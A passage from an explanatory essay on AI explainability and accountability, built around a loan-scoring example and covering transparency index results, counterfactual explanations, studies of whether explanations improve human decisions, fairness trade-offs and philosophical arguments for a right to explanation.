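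Companies scored an average of 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 17 points lower than in 2024 but 4 points higher than in 2023. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. Part of the fall since 2024 may reflect stricter marking, because the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM and Writer improved. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), argues that stronger public policy is needed to fill the most serious gaps.

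The results for DeepSeek and Alibaba support the argument about the loan threshold. Both companies release their models' weights, so anyone can download and inspect them, yet the companies scored only 32 and 26. A person can have every parameter of a model and still not know where its training data came from or how its developer handles complaints. Still, openness seems to go with disclosure in general, since the five companies that release weights scored higher on average than the eight that don't.

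The index measures disclosure, so a company could earn points by fully disclosing a bad practice. The scores are also a year old. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), they cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both companies have since released several newer models.

### Paperwork without accountability

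Accountability requires somebody to answer for a decision and face consequences if the answer is poor. Records and explanations cannot supply either, so the lender might keep every record the investigator could want and send the applicant a clear explanation without changing anything. Paperwork may even help people avoid blame, because if twelve employees signed the approval, each can claim to have relied on the others.

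Medsker and Virmani give three reasons to expect this with AI agents. No single person or company controls every step that leads to a harm, the systems act faster than people can intervene, and lawmakers wrote the rules on fault for sequences of human decisions. They add that regulators have been retreating, since the EU has delayed the AI Act's main duties and withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation.

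Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies a similar criticism to outside reviews. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators such as METR access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and is not independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with banks is weak on this last point, because a bank cannot send its supervisors away. On independence, METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

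Records can be useful even if they don't create accountability by themselves. An investigator with dated committee minutes can hold the lender to its stated reasons for the threshold. Without them, the lender can offer whatever reason now sounds best, or blame the software company. Having to write a report may also bring failures to light. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic's August report disclosed that the filters had been off for contractors for eleven months. In the same report, the company raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which a document meant only to reassure would probably have left out.

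The reply is persuasive about the value of records but leaves much of the objection unanswered. Anthropic decided what to publish, and an embarrassing disclosure is not a penalty. To do more, a record needs to identify someone with the authority to change the decision, date from when the decision was made, and reach an outsider who can penalize a bad answer. METR could obtain evidence but could impose little beyond bad publicity. Article 86 lets an applicant demand an explanation but gives no right to a different decision. An ombudsman who can demand the lender's file and order compensation is better placed, because the lender then has a reason to record, before anyone complains, who set the threshold and why.

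## Practical understanding: knowing what to do with the system or its decision

A loan officer and a refused applicant could read the lender's formula, test results and approval records and still not know what to do next. The officer has to decide whether to let the refusal stand, and the applicant whether to pay off debt, wait, complain or try another lender. Both need practical understanding, the officer to judge the system's output and the applicant to get a better one.

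### Understanding as a set of abilities

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating the understanding of an AI system as a set of abilities, grouped into six clusters. Its example is a system that ranks job applicants, but the clusters also fit the loan case.

| Ability | What it involves | Example in the loan case |
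|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing what a piece of information stands for | The officer reads 0.574 as a probability of repayment |
| Assessing | Judging when an output is inadequate or too likely to be | The officer sees that a bank error caused the late payments |
| Predicting | Anticipating the output for a given input | The applicant expects another refusal with two late payments |
| Intervening | Acting on the system or its inputs to reach a goal | The applicant works out what to change |
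| Explaining | Giving the causes of an output, or describing how the parts interact | The officer tells the applicant what lowered the score |
| Designing | Specifying the parts so that the whole meets its requirements | A developer builds a replacement |

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but that doesn't make them better goals for everyone. Neither the officer nor the applicant needs to be able to design a model. The officer mainly needs to assess outputs, while the applicant needs to predict them and to intervene, which means reasoning backwards from the desired result to the changes that would produce it.

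One objection is that abilities result from understanding but don't constitute it. Someone may understand a decision but lack the words to explain it. It also seems possible to show the abilities without understanding, by repeating an explanation by rote or guessing an output correctly. Speith and colleagues reply that reciting and guessing don't count as explaining and predicting, and that a careful test can tell the difference, for example by asking for predictions about many different cases. They grant that abilities may not capture everything philosophers mean by understanding.

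The objection matters less for practical understanding, because here the ability is what the person needs. An applicant who understood every detail of the refusal but did not know what to do about it would lack practical understanding. An applicant who knows what to change but cannot afford to change it still has that understanding.

On this account, researchers should measure understanding by testing what people can do, not by asking how well they feel they understand.

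### Finding the smallest change

The best-known method for helping people affected by a decision is the counterfactual explanation, which states which changes to the inputs would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes it as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and argues that none of this requires describing how the model works inside. In the paper's example, a lender tells someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 that they would have been offered it with an income of £45,000.

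Many such statements are true of any refusal, so Wachter and colleagues look for the one that changes the inputs least. A computer keeps the model fixed and searches for altered inputs x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual inputs, x′ is the altered inputs, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term penalises any gap between f(x′) and y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The computer raises λ, the weight on the penalty, until the output is close enough to y′. The search uses standard techniques for training models, so it also works on neural networks.

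The result depends on how one measures distance, because a change of 500 euros and a change of two late payments have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (the median distance of people's values from the median value) and adding up the scaled changes. A change then counts for less if people differ widely on that input. This method also favours solutions that alter few inputs, which are easier to read.

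Suppose that among the lender's customers this deviation is 800 euros for monthly income, 15 percentage points for the debt share and 1 for the number of late payments. The refused applicant scored 0.3 and needs 1.386 to be approved. Each row of the table gives a change that would be enough for approval if everything else stayed the same.

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from 2,500 to 3,860 euros | 1.39 | 1.7 |
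| Debt falls from 60 to 5 per cent of income | 1.40 | 3.7 |
| Late payments fall from three to none | 1.80 | 3.0 |
| Late payments fall to one and debt to 50 per cent | 1.50 | 2.7 |

By this measure the smallest change is the higher income. But if the customers' incomes were more alike, with a deviation of 400 euros, the distance for that change would double to 3.4. The smallest change would then be to have one late payment and earn about 2,610 euros, even though the applicant and the formula would be the same.

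### Changes that nobody can make

A change can be small by this measure and still be impossible in practice. The extra 1,360 euros a month would be a pay rise of 54 per cent. Cutting debt payments to 5 per cent of income would mean paying 125 euros a month instead of 1,500. The applicant can't undo the late payments.

Wachter and colleagues met a more serious version of this problem when they tested their method on a small neural network that they had trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam results. With a cruder measure of distance, the method produced impossible values, including fractions for race and a negative grade average. With a better measure and race limited to valid values, the results were sensible, but according to those for Black students, they would have had an average predicted score if their exam result had been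 different and they had been white.

Such a statement is useless as advice, but it could help someone who wants to contest the decision, since it shows that the model treated them differently because of their race. But a counterfactual that does not change race does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the output depends on the inputs.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, taking into account what those people can change. If a lender gives only one, it chooses which one the applicant hears about.

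### Inputs that move together

Each row of the table assumes that all the other inputs stay fixed. This is unrealistic for income, because the model uses debt as a share of income. Someone who spends 60 per cent of a 3,860-euro income on debt pays 2,316 euros a month, but the applicant pays 1,500. If the applicant's pay rose and the debt payments stayed at 1,500 euros, the debt share would fall too, and an income of about 3,450 euros would be enough. The counterfactual is correct for the formula, but it overstates the pay rise the applicant needs by about 400 euros a month.

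Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignores how inputs affect one another. They defend this partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and partly because people can use counterfactuals to check the data for mistakes. The second reason is a good one. If a bank error produced all three late payments, correcting the record changes only that input, so the new score would be 1.8. Holding the other inputs fixed suits an applicant who is looking for errors, but it can mislead one who is planning what to do.

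An input can also predict repayment without causing it. Suppose late payments predict default mainly because people with irregular pay are prone to both. If the applicant set up automatic payments, the model would put their probability of repaying at 86 per cent once the old late payments no longer counted. But their pay would still be irregular, so their real chance of repaying might hardly change. Paying off other debts is more likely to improve that chance, because it leaves more money each month for the new loan.

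Advice that only raises an applicant's score may lead them into a loan they cannot repay, which harms them as well as the lender. Good advice therefore requires some knowledge of what makes people default, which the scoring formula doesn't contain. The advice may also become outdated if the lender changes the model before the applicant reapplies.

### What affected people ask

Counterfactuals address a need that researchers identified in advance. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) instead let people ask whatever they liked about one of two systems. One was an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency commissioned to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work but never put into operation. Like the loan model, it used logistic regression. The other was a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people receiving care.

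The 24 participants had little or no experience with AI. Those who considered the employment algorithm were mostly job-seekers and personnel counsellors, and those who considered the wristband were mostly retired people and care workers. Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they questioned a researcher in two 15-minute rounds, and the researcher answered from prepared information. In the second round, they also had a list of questions that earlier researchers had compiled from AI practitioners.

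| Subject | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 187 | Which features does it consider? What mistakes does it make? |
| Use | 89 | How do people operate it? How does it fit into the organisation? |
| Context | 69 | Why introduce it? Who is responsible? |
| Data | 43 | Where do the data come from? Are they safe? |

The count for specifications is high partly because participants asked many of those questions only after seeing the practitioners' list. Most questions about data also came up only after they had seen it. Participants asked unprompted about the intention behind a system, a category the practitioners' list did not include.

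Participants' questions also depended on the system. The employment algorithm accounted for 28 of the 31 questions about input features, and the wristband for 30 of the 31 about everyday operation, such as whether it was waterproof. Participants who saw high risks tended to ask why an institution wanted the system, and those who saw low risks asked how it worked. In the end, 11 of the 12 participants voted for the wristband. Five voted for the employment algorithm, six voted against it, and one declined to vote.

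The answers made nine participants more confident in their decision, but only four said they understood the system better afterwards, and six said they understood it less. The six may have learned something, because new information can make people aware of what they don't know. Some participants felt they were missing something but couldn't say what. Others wanted to know how the researcher or their family would vote. A few saw little point in understanding the system because they thought nobody would take their interests into account.

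The findings are better evidence about people judging a proposed system than about people who have just been refused something. Some participants asked about corrections and rights of appeal, and several wanted to know how the algorithm would handle their own case. But the resulting catalogue of questions doesn't include what someone would have to change to get a better result, perhaps because nobody in the study had received a result. This omission doesn't show that affected people don't want recourse. The study suggests that a list of counterfactuals would leave many of their questions unanswered, and that an institution should be ready to explain why it uses the system at all.

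### Whether explanations improve decisions

The loan officer's task is to accept the system's output when it is right and override it when it is wrong. An explanation can make officers accept more correct outputs without helping them recognize which outputs are correct, because they may just be accepting more outputs overall. Experiments therefore have to measure both how often officers accept correct outputs and how often they override incorrect ones.

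Two experiments published in 2021 gave early reasons for doubt. In the apartment-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and colleagues, seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its large mistakes. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not it was correct, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

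*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between options, such as whether a review was genuine or fake. People who received both an AI system's prediction and an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked alone, across 4,589 participants. But they performed only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the prediction without an explanation, across 7,706 participants.

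Even that figure may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but 0.05 in those with the lowest, which is not distinguishable from zero. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The result for counterfactuals is weak evidence about how useful they are to a refused applicant, since the participants were making decisions, not trying to get a better decision for themselves. The analysis covers only accuracy, so explanations could still have helped people learn or justify their decisions.

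The experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows where a small gain can come from. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. An AI system gave them advice that was correct 75 per cent of the time, and half the participants also saw an explanation in ordinary language.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
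| Accepted correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode incorrect advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points because people followed the advice more often and the advice was usually right. People showed no sign of getting better at spotting wrong advice, and the small fall in the second row could be due to chance. Even the best-performing group made the right decision only 66.9 per cent of the time, so its members would have done better to accept every piece of advice.

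Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the system's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the car's specifications. They had chosen the advertisements so that the advice was equally reliable whether or not these verdicts agreed. People still took agreement as a reason to accept the advice, but made no use of disagreement. Seeing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent, but lowered the rate of overriding incorrect advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right only half the time, seeing the separate verdicts would make their decisions slightly worse.

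Fluent explanations from language models carry a similar risk. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a prediction were fairly good at relying on it more when it was accurate. Adding explanations of varying persuasiveness made people rely on the predictions more, but their reliance on inaccurate predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on accurate ones, so their average accuracy did not clearly improve.

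### When people can check the explanation

Some explanations do help people catch mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of task. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved working out the missing part of a pattern. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when participants saw the AI system's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after they saw an explanation. Their confidence stayed level after the answer but rose after the explanation. In a second experiment with the same kind of puzzle and 100 people, no form of explanation did significantly better than the answer alone.

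The result was very different when 80 people worked on verbal logic problems from the American law school entrance exam. The AI system's answers were right 60 per cent of the time.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Incorrect AI answers they put right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and the probability of each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
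| Answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

People with the language model's explanations did better than the AI system alone, which is rare in this research. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Even the participants with these explanations left more than half of the mistakes uncorrected.

This difference probably arises because readers can check a verbal argument against the problem step by step, while a description of a visual pattern may be harder to check. If so, an explanation will help the loan officer most when it points to something the officer can verify. The officer can't test a statement that late payments lowered the score by 1.5. But with a list of the three payments, their dates and the bank's records, the officer might find that the bank was at fault.

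### Doctors who wanted to compare judgements

A study in a Norwegian hospital suggests that experienced professionals want this kind of check. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Over 18 months they interviewed the developers, attended their meetings and spent 73 hours observing clinicians, who tried the system on nine infants.

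The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations such as attributions, but when asked what would be useful, the clinicians couldn't say. So the developers showed them a prediction without an explanation and waited for questions. The second infant worried the clinicians slightly, but the system put the risk at 1 per cent. One clinician then asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether it and the clinicians were "thinking alike".

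The developers responded with a simple graph of the predicted risk for each five seconds of video. For the third infant the overall risk was 8 per cent, but the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part, saw a clenched fist, and judged that, without other signs, it was probably a coincidence. They could use the graph to find where to apply their own expertise, although it didn't explain how the model worked.

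The system and the clinicians seriously disagreed about only one infant. The system estimated a risk of 76 per cent, but the clinicians had thought it was low. They watched the video again and did a further assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

This is good evidence about what these clinicians found useful, and it shows that asking people what they need may not be enough. It is weak evidence that the graph improved their decisions, because only three clinicians took part, the developers could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, and a confident diagnosis usually has to wait until a child is one or two years old. The used-car experiment is another reason for caution, because people could see exactly where the system's verdicts conflicted and did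 nothing with the information. Expertise may explain the difference, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

### What instructions and refusal notices should contain

Besides the performance figures and guidance on interpretation that the AI Act calls for, the instructions for use should help a loan officer decide about a particular case. They should include:

- what each input leaves out, such as the reason for a late payment
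- where to find the original records behind each input
- when the officer may override the result, and whom to ask in other cases
- how accurate officers are when they use the system, and not just how accurate the model is alone

The last item is easy to overlook. The used-car experiment shows that people using a system can do worse than the system does by itself, and a provider that tested only the model would not notice this.

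A refusal notice has to let the applicant check the data, see what would change the result and know where to object, all in terms the applicant understands. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a lender who blames a refusal on the applicant's income and "character". Most people know what income is, but "character" is vague. With the help of 1,440 participants, they developed a questionnaire that measures how well people think they understand each of a model's inputs. Even the loan model's simple-looking inputs may leave an applicant wondering whether rent counts as debt or how long a late payment stays "recent".

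Defining the terms can also turn up a better course of action. Suppose the lender counts late payments from the past 12 months, and two of the applicant's three will be too old to count by March. A useful notice might then read:

> We refused your application because we estimated a 57 per cent chance that you would repay the loan, and we require 80 per cent. We based this on a monthly income of 2,500 euros before tax, monthly loan and credit card payments of 1,500 euros, and three payments that were more than 30 days late in the past 12 months. If any of this is wrong, or if the late payments were not your fault, you can send us evidence and a loan officer will reconsider your application. From March, two of the late payments will no longer count. If you make no more late payments and your income stays the same, our current rules would allow us to approve this loan once your loan and credit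 card payments fall to 1,390 euros a month or less. We may change these rules before then, and meeting them does not guarantee that you can afford the loan.

The applicant can now wait until March and reduce debt payments by 110 euros a month, which is far more realistic than any option in the earlier table. The formula alone could not have produced this advice, because it doesn't contain the dates of the late payments.

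The lender should test such a notice on readers before using it. It could ask them whether someone with one late payment and debt payments of 1,300 euros would get the loan, and what they would do if the lender had recorded their income incorrectly. Asking only whether they find the notice clear would not be enough.

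## Ethical understanding: whether the decision can be justified

An applicant who has read the refusal notice knows which facts lowered the score and what to do by March, but may still doubt that late payments ought to count. The applicant needs ethical understanding to settle that doubt.

### Why a cause is not a justifying reason

The causal account of the refusal is complete, including the statistical fit that gave late payments a weight of −0.5. But it doesn't show that late payments should count, because a conclusion about what the lender ought to do needs at least one premise about what is right. The lender might offer the premise that it may refuse people whose past conduct makes default likely. The applicant could dispute that premise, or reply that a payment delayed by a bank error isn't the applicant's conduct.

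In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) imagines an algorithm that rejects Nora, a competent job candidate, because she is a woman. That explanation is true and Nora can understand it, but it doesn't give her a reason to accept the rejection.

The same cause can also have a better or worse rationale. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023), a mortgage applicant learns that a lack of long-term loan history made the difference. The applicant would receive the same explanation whether the lender counts loan history because it indicates responsible use of credit or only because it correlates with affluence. Taylor considers the second basis arguably less fair and more likely to entrench inequality.

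### What a justification has to cover

To justify the refusal, the lender has to defend its aim, the relevance of the model's inputs, the burden on refused applicants who would have repaid, and the way the model treats different groups.

The aim of the loan formula might be to limit the lender's losses or to keep people out of debts they cannot manage. Both aims are defensible, but they support different rules. A lender that cared mainly about preventing unmanageable debt would want to know how much the applicant has left to live on after rent, which the formula leaves out.

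An input or target can work well statistically and still be wrong for the system's purpose. Kasirzadeh cites a study of systems meant to give scarce healthcare to the patients who would benefit most. The systems measured benefit by predicted healthcare costs, with morally troubling results for Black patients. Costs depend on how much care people get as well as how much they need, so a system that predicted costs accurately could still give care to the wrong patients.

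The four-to-one cost ratio that would justify the lender's cutoff of 0.80 leaves out what a refusal costs people who would have repaid. If such a person loses as much from a refusal as the lender does, counting both losses would lower the cutoff to 0.67. The applicant, at 0.574, would pass only if the applicant's loss were about twice the lender's. Defaulting harms borrowers too, and counting that harm would raise the cutoff again. The lender's records can help estimate these losses, but somebody has to decide how much each should matter.

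### When measures of fairness conflict

The treatment of groups raises a harder problem, because several reasonable standards of equal treatment cannot all hold at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the conflict from one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova was writing about predictions of crime. In the loan case, "positive" means "predicted to default", so the lender refuses everyone who tests positive. The symbols then have these meanings for any group of applicants:

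- p is the share who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who would have repaid whom the lender refuses.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N applicants, N·p would default, and the lender refuses N·p·(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying the number of correct refusals by this ratio gives the number of mistaken refusals. Dividing that by N·(1 − p), the number of people who would have repaid, gives the FPR.

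Suppose 20 per cent of applicants in group A would default and 40 per cent in group B. The model seems to treat the groups alike. In both, 60 per cent of the applicants it flags as likely to default would do so (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 30 per cent of those who would default (an FNR of 0.3).

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Would default, and the lender refuses them | 140 | 280 |
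| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, but the lender refuses them | 93 | 187 |
| Share of would-be repayers refused (FPR) | 11.7% | 31.1% |

A refusal is equally likely to be correct in either group, but people who would have repaid are almost three times as likely to be refused in group B as in group A.

The lender could remove this difference only by creating another. If it kept the PPV at 0.6 and lowered group B's FPR to 11.7 per cent, it would have to approve about 74 per cent of group B's would-be defaulters, compared with 30 per cent of group A's. If it could predict well enough to equalise both error rates at group A's levels, the PPV in group B would rise to 0.8. Then 40 per cent of the people refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 20 per cent in group B.

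This conflict lay behind a well-known dispute about COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica called it biased because it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, used a different standard and replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. An earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), gives false positive rates in the same data of 45 per cent for black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28 and 48 per cent. Since 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants went on to reoffend, these rates imply a PPV of about 0.62 for black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants, so Northpointe's figures were sound as well.

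Better design removes the conflict only if it makes the model perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a perfectly calibrated score and base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, in which the groups' error rates differ at every threshold. A separate threshold for each group can equalise the error rates, but two people with the same score may then get different decisions. Removing all information about group membership from the inputs does not help either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when base rates differ, removing that information both overall and within each outcome class removes everything that could predict the outcome.

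Which standard should come first depends on what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false positive rates matter most for detention, because a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. For a screening test that only leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter more. Lending falls between these cases, because a mistaken refusal is less serious than a mistaken detention but can still leave someone without a home or a business. The reason the default rates differ also matters. If group B defaults more often because earlier lenders charged its members higher interest, a lender that takes the 40 per cent as given continues that disadvantage.

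The auditor's figures show this choice, but the lender still has to make it, because fairness is, as Chouldechova puts it, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

If the lender has to choose, it is natural to think that it owes applicants its reasons. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the most developed argument for this in *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022). It can be set out as follows:

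1. People have a right to something if it is necessary to protect a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, and if providing it comes at a tolerable cost.
2. People who are subject to hierarchical institutions they cannot reasonably avoid have such an interest in *informed self-advocacy*.
3. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucratic rules threaten that interest.
4. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
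5. Decision-makers can provide them at a tolerable cost.
6. People therefore have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Informed self-advocacy is the ability to tell decision-makers about one's interests and values, adjust one's behaviour to the rules, and challenge mistakes or unfairness. Vredenburgh illustrates its importance with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him and so can't obey the rules or defend himself. The argument also applies to private companies if they control goods that people can hardly do without. A refused loan applicant can try another lender, which weakens the second premise a little, though less if every lender uses similar scores.

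To plan ahead, the applicant needs to know the lender's rules and some general facts about what leads people to repay. To challenge the decision or the rules, the applicant needs a different kind of explanation, which Vredenburgh calls normative. It states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it.

Most of the controversy concerns the fourth premise, because evidence of wrongdoing might be enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Most people have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what the score meant. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected them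 over a credit score may not know that the employer used it as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful proxy.

To limit costs, Vredenburgh asks decision-makers only for a high-level description of their rules, with free expert help for people using it. An Australian case shows that such a description can help people correct mistakes. A government algorithm for detecting overpaid welfare benefits spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, so it wrongly sent debt notices to people with irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised this general method, people could correct these mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

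In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. One reply is that the people affected cannot tell beforehand whether theirs is one of these cases. A loan refusal caused by a clerk's typing error looks like any other until somebody sees the income figure the lender used. This reply supports giving everyone some basic information, though perhaps not the lender's full reasoning.

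### Kasirzadeh's reasons, values and stakeholders

Vredenburgh argues that the lender must give reasons, but says less about how to examine them. Kasirzadeh addresses this with a framework of *reasons*, *values* and *stakeholders*. The reasons are six kinds of explanation, and each rests on value judgements that people can question. The table applies the six kinds to the loan.

| Kind of explanation | What the lender could say | Value judgement to question |
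|---|---|---|
| Correlational | Late payments went with default in past records | Is a correlation enough to refuse someone? |
| Causal or counterfactual | With no late payments, you would have passed | Which characteristics may one treat as changeable? |
| Example-based | A similar applicant with one late payment passed | Who counts as similar? |
| Mathematical | We fitted the weights to minimise prediction errors | Should statistical optimisation decide this at all? |
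| Representational | We describe you by income, debt share and late payments | What do these three numbers leave out? |
| Training data | The weights come from our earlier borrowers | Whom do the records include, and which errors are worse? |

The last three kinds concern design. Kasirzadeh argues that most technical work on explanation neglects them, even though someone must choose a model's inputs before any method can rank those inputs. For the refused applicant, an attribution method could never rank "the bank was at fault", because the model has no such input.

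Kasirzadeh adds philosophers, ethicists and social scientists to the six stakeholder roles of Tomsett and colleagues. Including them is sensible when reviewing a system before anyone uses it, because there are not yet any refused applicants to raise objections.

The framework shows where a decision depends on value judgements, but not which judgements are right. Two people could ask all six questions and still disagree about whether late payments should count. Kasirzadeh proposes it as a guide for consequential decisions, and would allow a shorter version where less is at stake.

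### The objection that people are opaque too

Bank managers refused loans on instinct long before anyone automated the decision, so holding a formula to a higher standard may seem unfair. Taylor points out that a right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced.

Vredenburgh can accept the comparison between algorithms and human decision-makers, because her argument applies to any institution whose fairness depends on informed self-advocacy. A loan officer who refuses applicants without saying why violates their right to an explanation, just as a bank that uses a secret algorithm does. On this view, the history of unexplained refusals is a reason to require bank managers to explain their decisions too.

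Kasirzadeh's framework survives the objection for a different reason. People can ask which facts a decision took into account, and why those facts mattered, without tracing a brain or a neural network. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a 96-year-old man was caught speeding in a school zone in Rhode Island while driving his sick son to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man" and dismissed the case. Nobody could have predicted this from a formula, but the judge gave a public reason that others could assess. A stated reason may hide a prejudice, so it also helps to compare a judge's or lender's decisions across many cases.

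A harder version of the objection is that good judgement sometimes cannot be put into words. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that explanations support self-advocacy only if they are reliable and others can verify them. They say these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers, whether people or AI systems, have to discover the right criteria as they go. Demanding full explanations would then make decisions worse, so self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to them. They still think people are sometimes owed such explanations on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

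This objection has little force against the loan formula, because the lender fixed its criteria in advance. It is more serious for a panel choosing among research proposals, or a language model reading free-text applications. Vredenburgh's concession that explanations may be more abstract when an institution distributes benefits partly answers it.

### The objection that outcomes matter more than reasons

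Taylor doubts that there are reasons behind automated decisions. On this view, asking a system to justify itself is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company behind the system may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their results, so that a system that consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility can be condemned without finding out why it does so.

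Outcomes are often the better evidence of discrimination, and Vredenburgh uses them. American employment law requires employers to justify suspicious statistical patterns. One official rule of thumb is that a protected group's selection rate should be more than 80 per cent of the most successful group's. In the lending example, the approval rates would be 77 per cent for group A and 53 per cent for group B. The ratio is about 70 per cent, so under this rule the lender would have to justify the difference.

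But outcomes cannot replace reasons altogether. Someone who judges the lender by results has to decide whether equal PPVs or equal FPRs matter more, and the results can't determine that. Kasirzadeh's questions about values therefore apply to the audit as much as to the model. A lender with good overall figures can also refuse a particular applicant by mistake. The formula has no reasons, but the people who chose its inputs and threshold presumably had some, and a regulator could require them to disclose these. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect fairness and individual autonomy.

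Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, argues that opaque systems suit users who don't ask for reasons, and that people who stop asking fail to develop their moral capacity. A loan officer, for example, might get used to passing on refusals without wondering whether they are right. This is plausible, but Khalili supports it with philosophical argument, not evidence about users. An officer could also rely on an opaque score and still care whether the lender's rules are fair.

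### Justifications written by a model

Unlike the loan formula, a language model can produce a justification on request. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, September 2026) tested how well such justifications stand up to questioning. It gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer and scored how well each model defended its verdict, whatever the verdict was.

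For each dilemma, the researchers separated the reasoning a model produced before its verdict from the justification it gave afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the type of argument in each text, such as an argument from consequences, and wrote the critical questions that apply to that type. The model under test answered them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether the claims were reasonable to believe, relevant, and enough to support the conclusion. The two judges agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed on any point, and people settled the disagreements.

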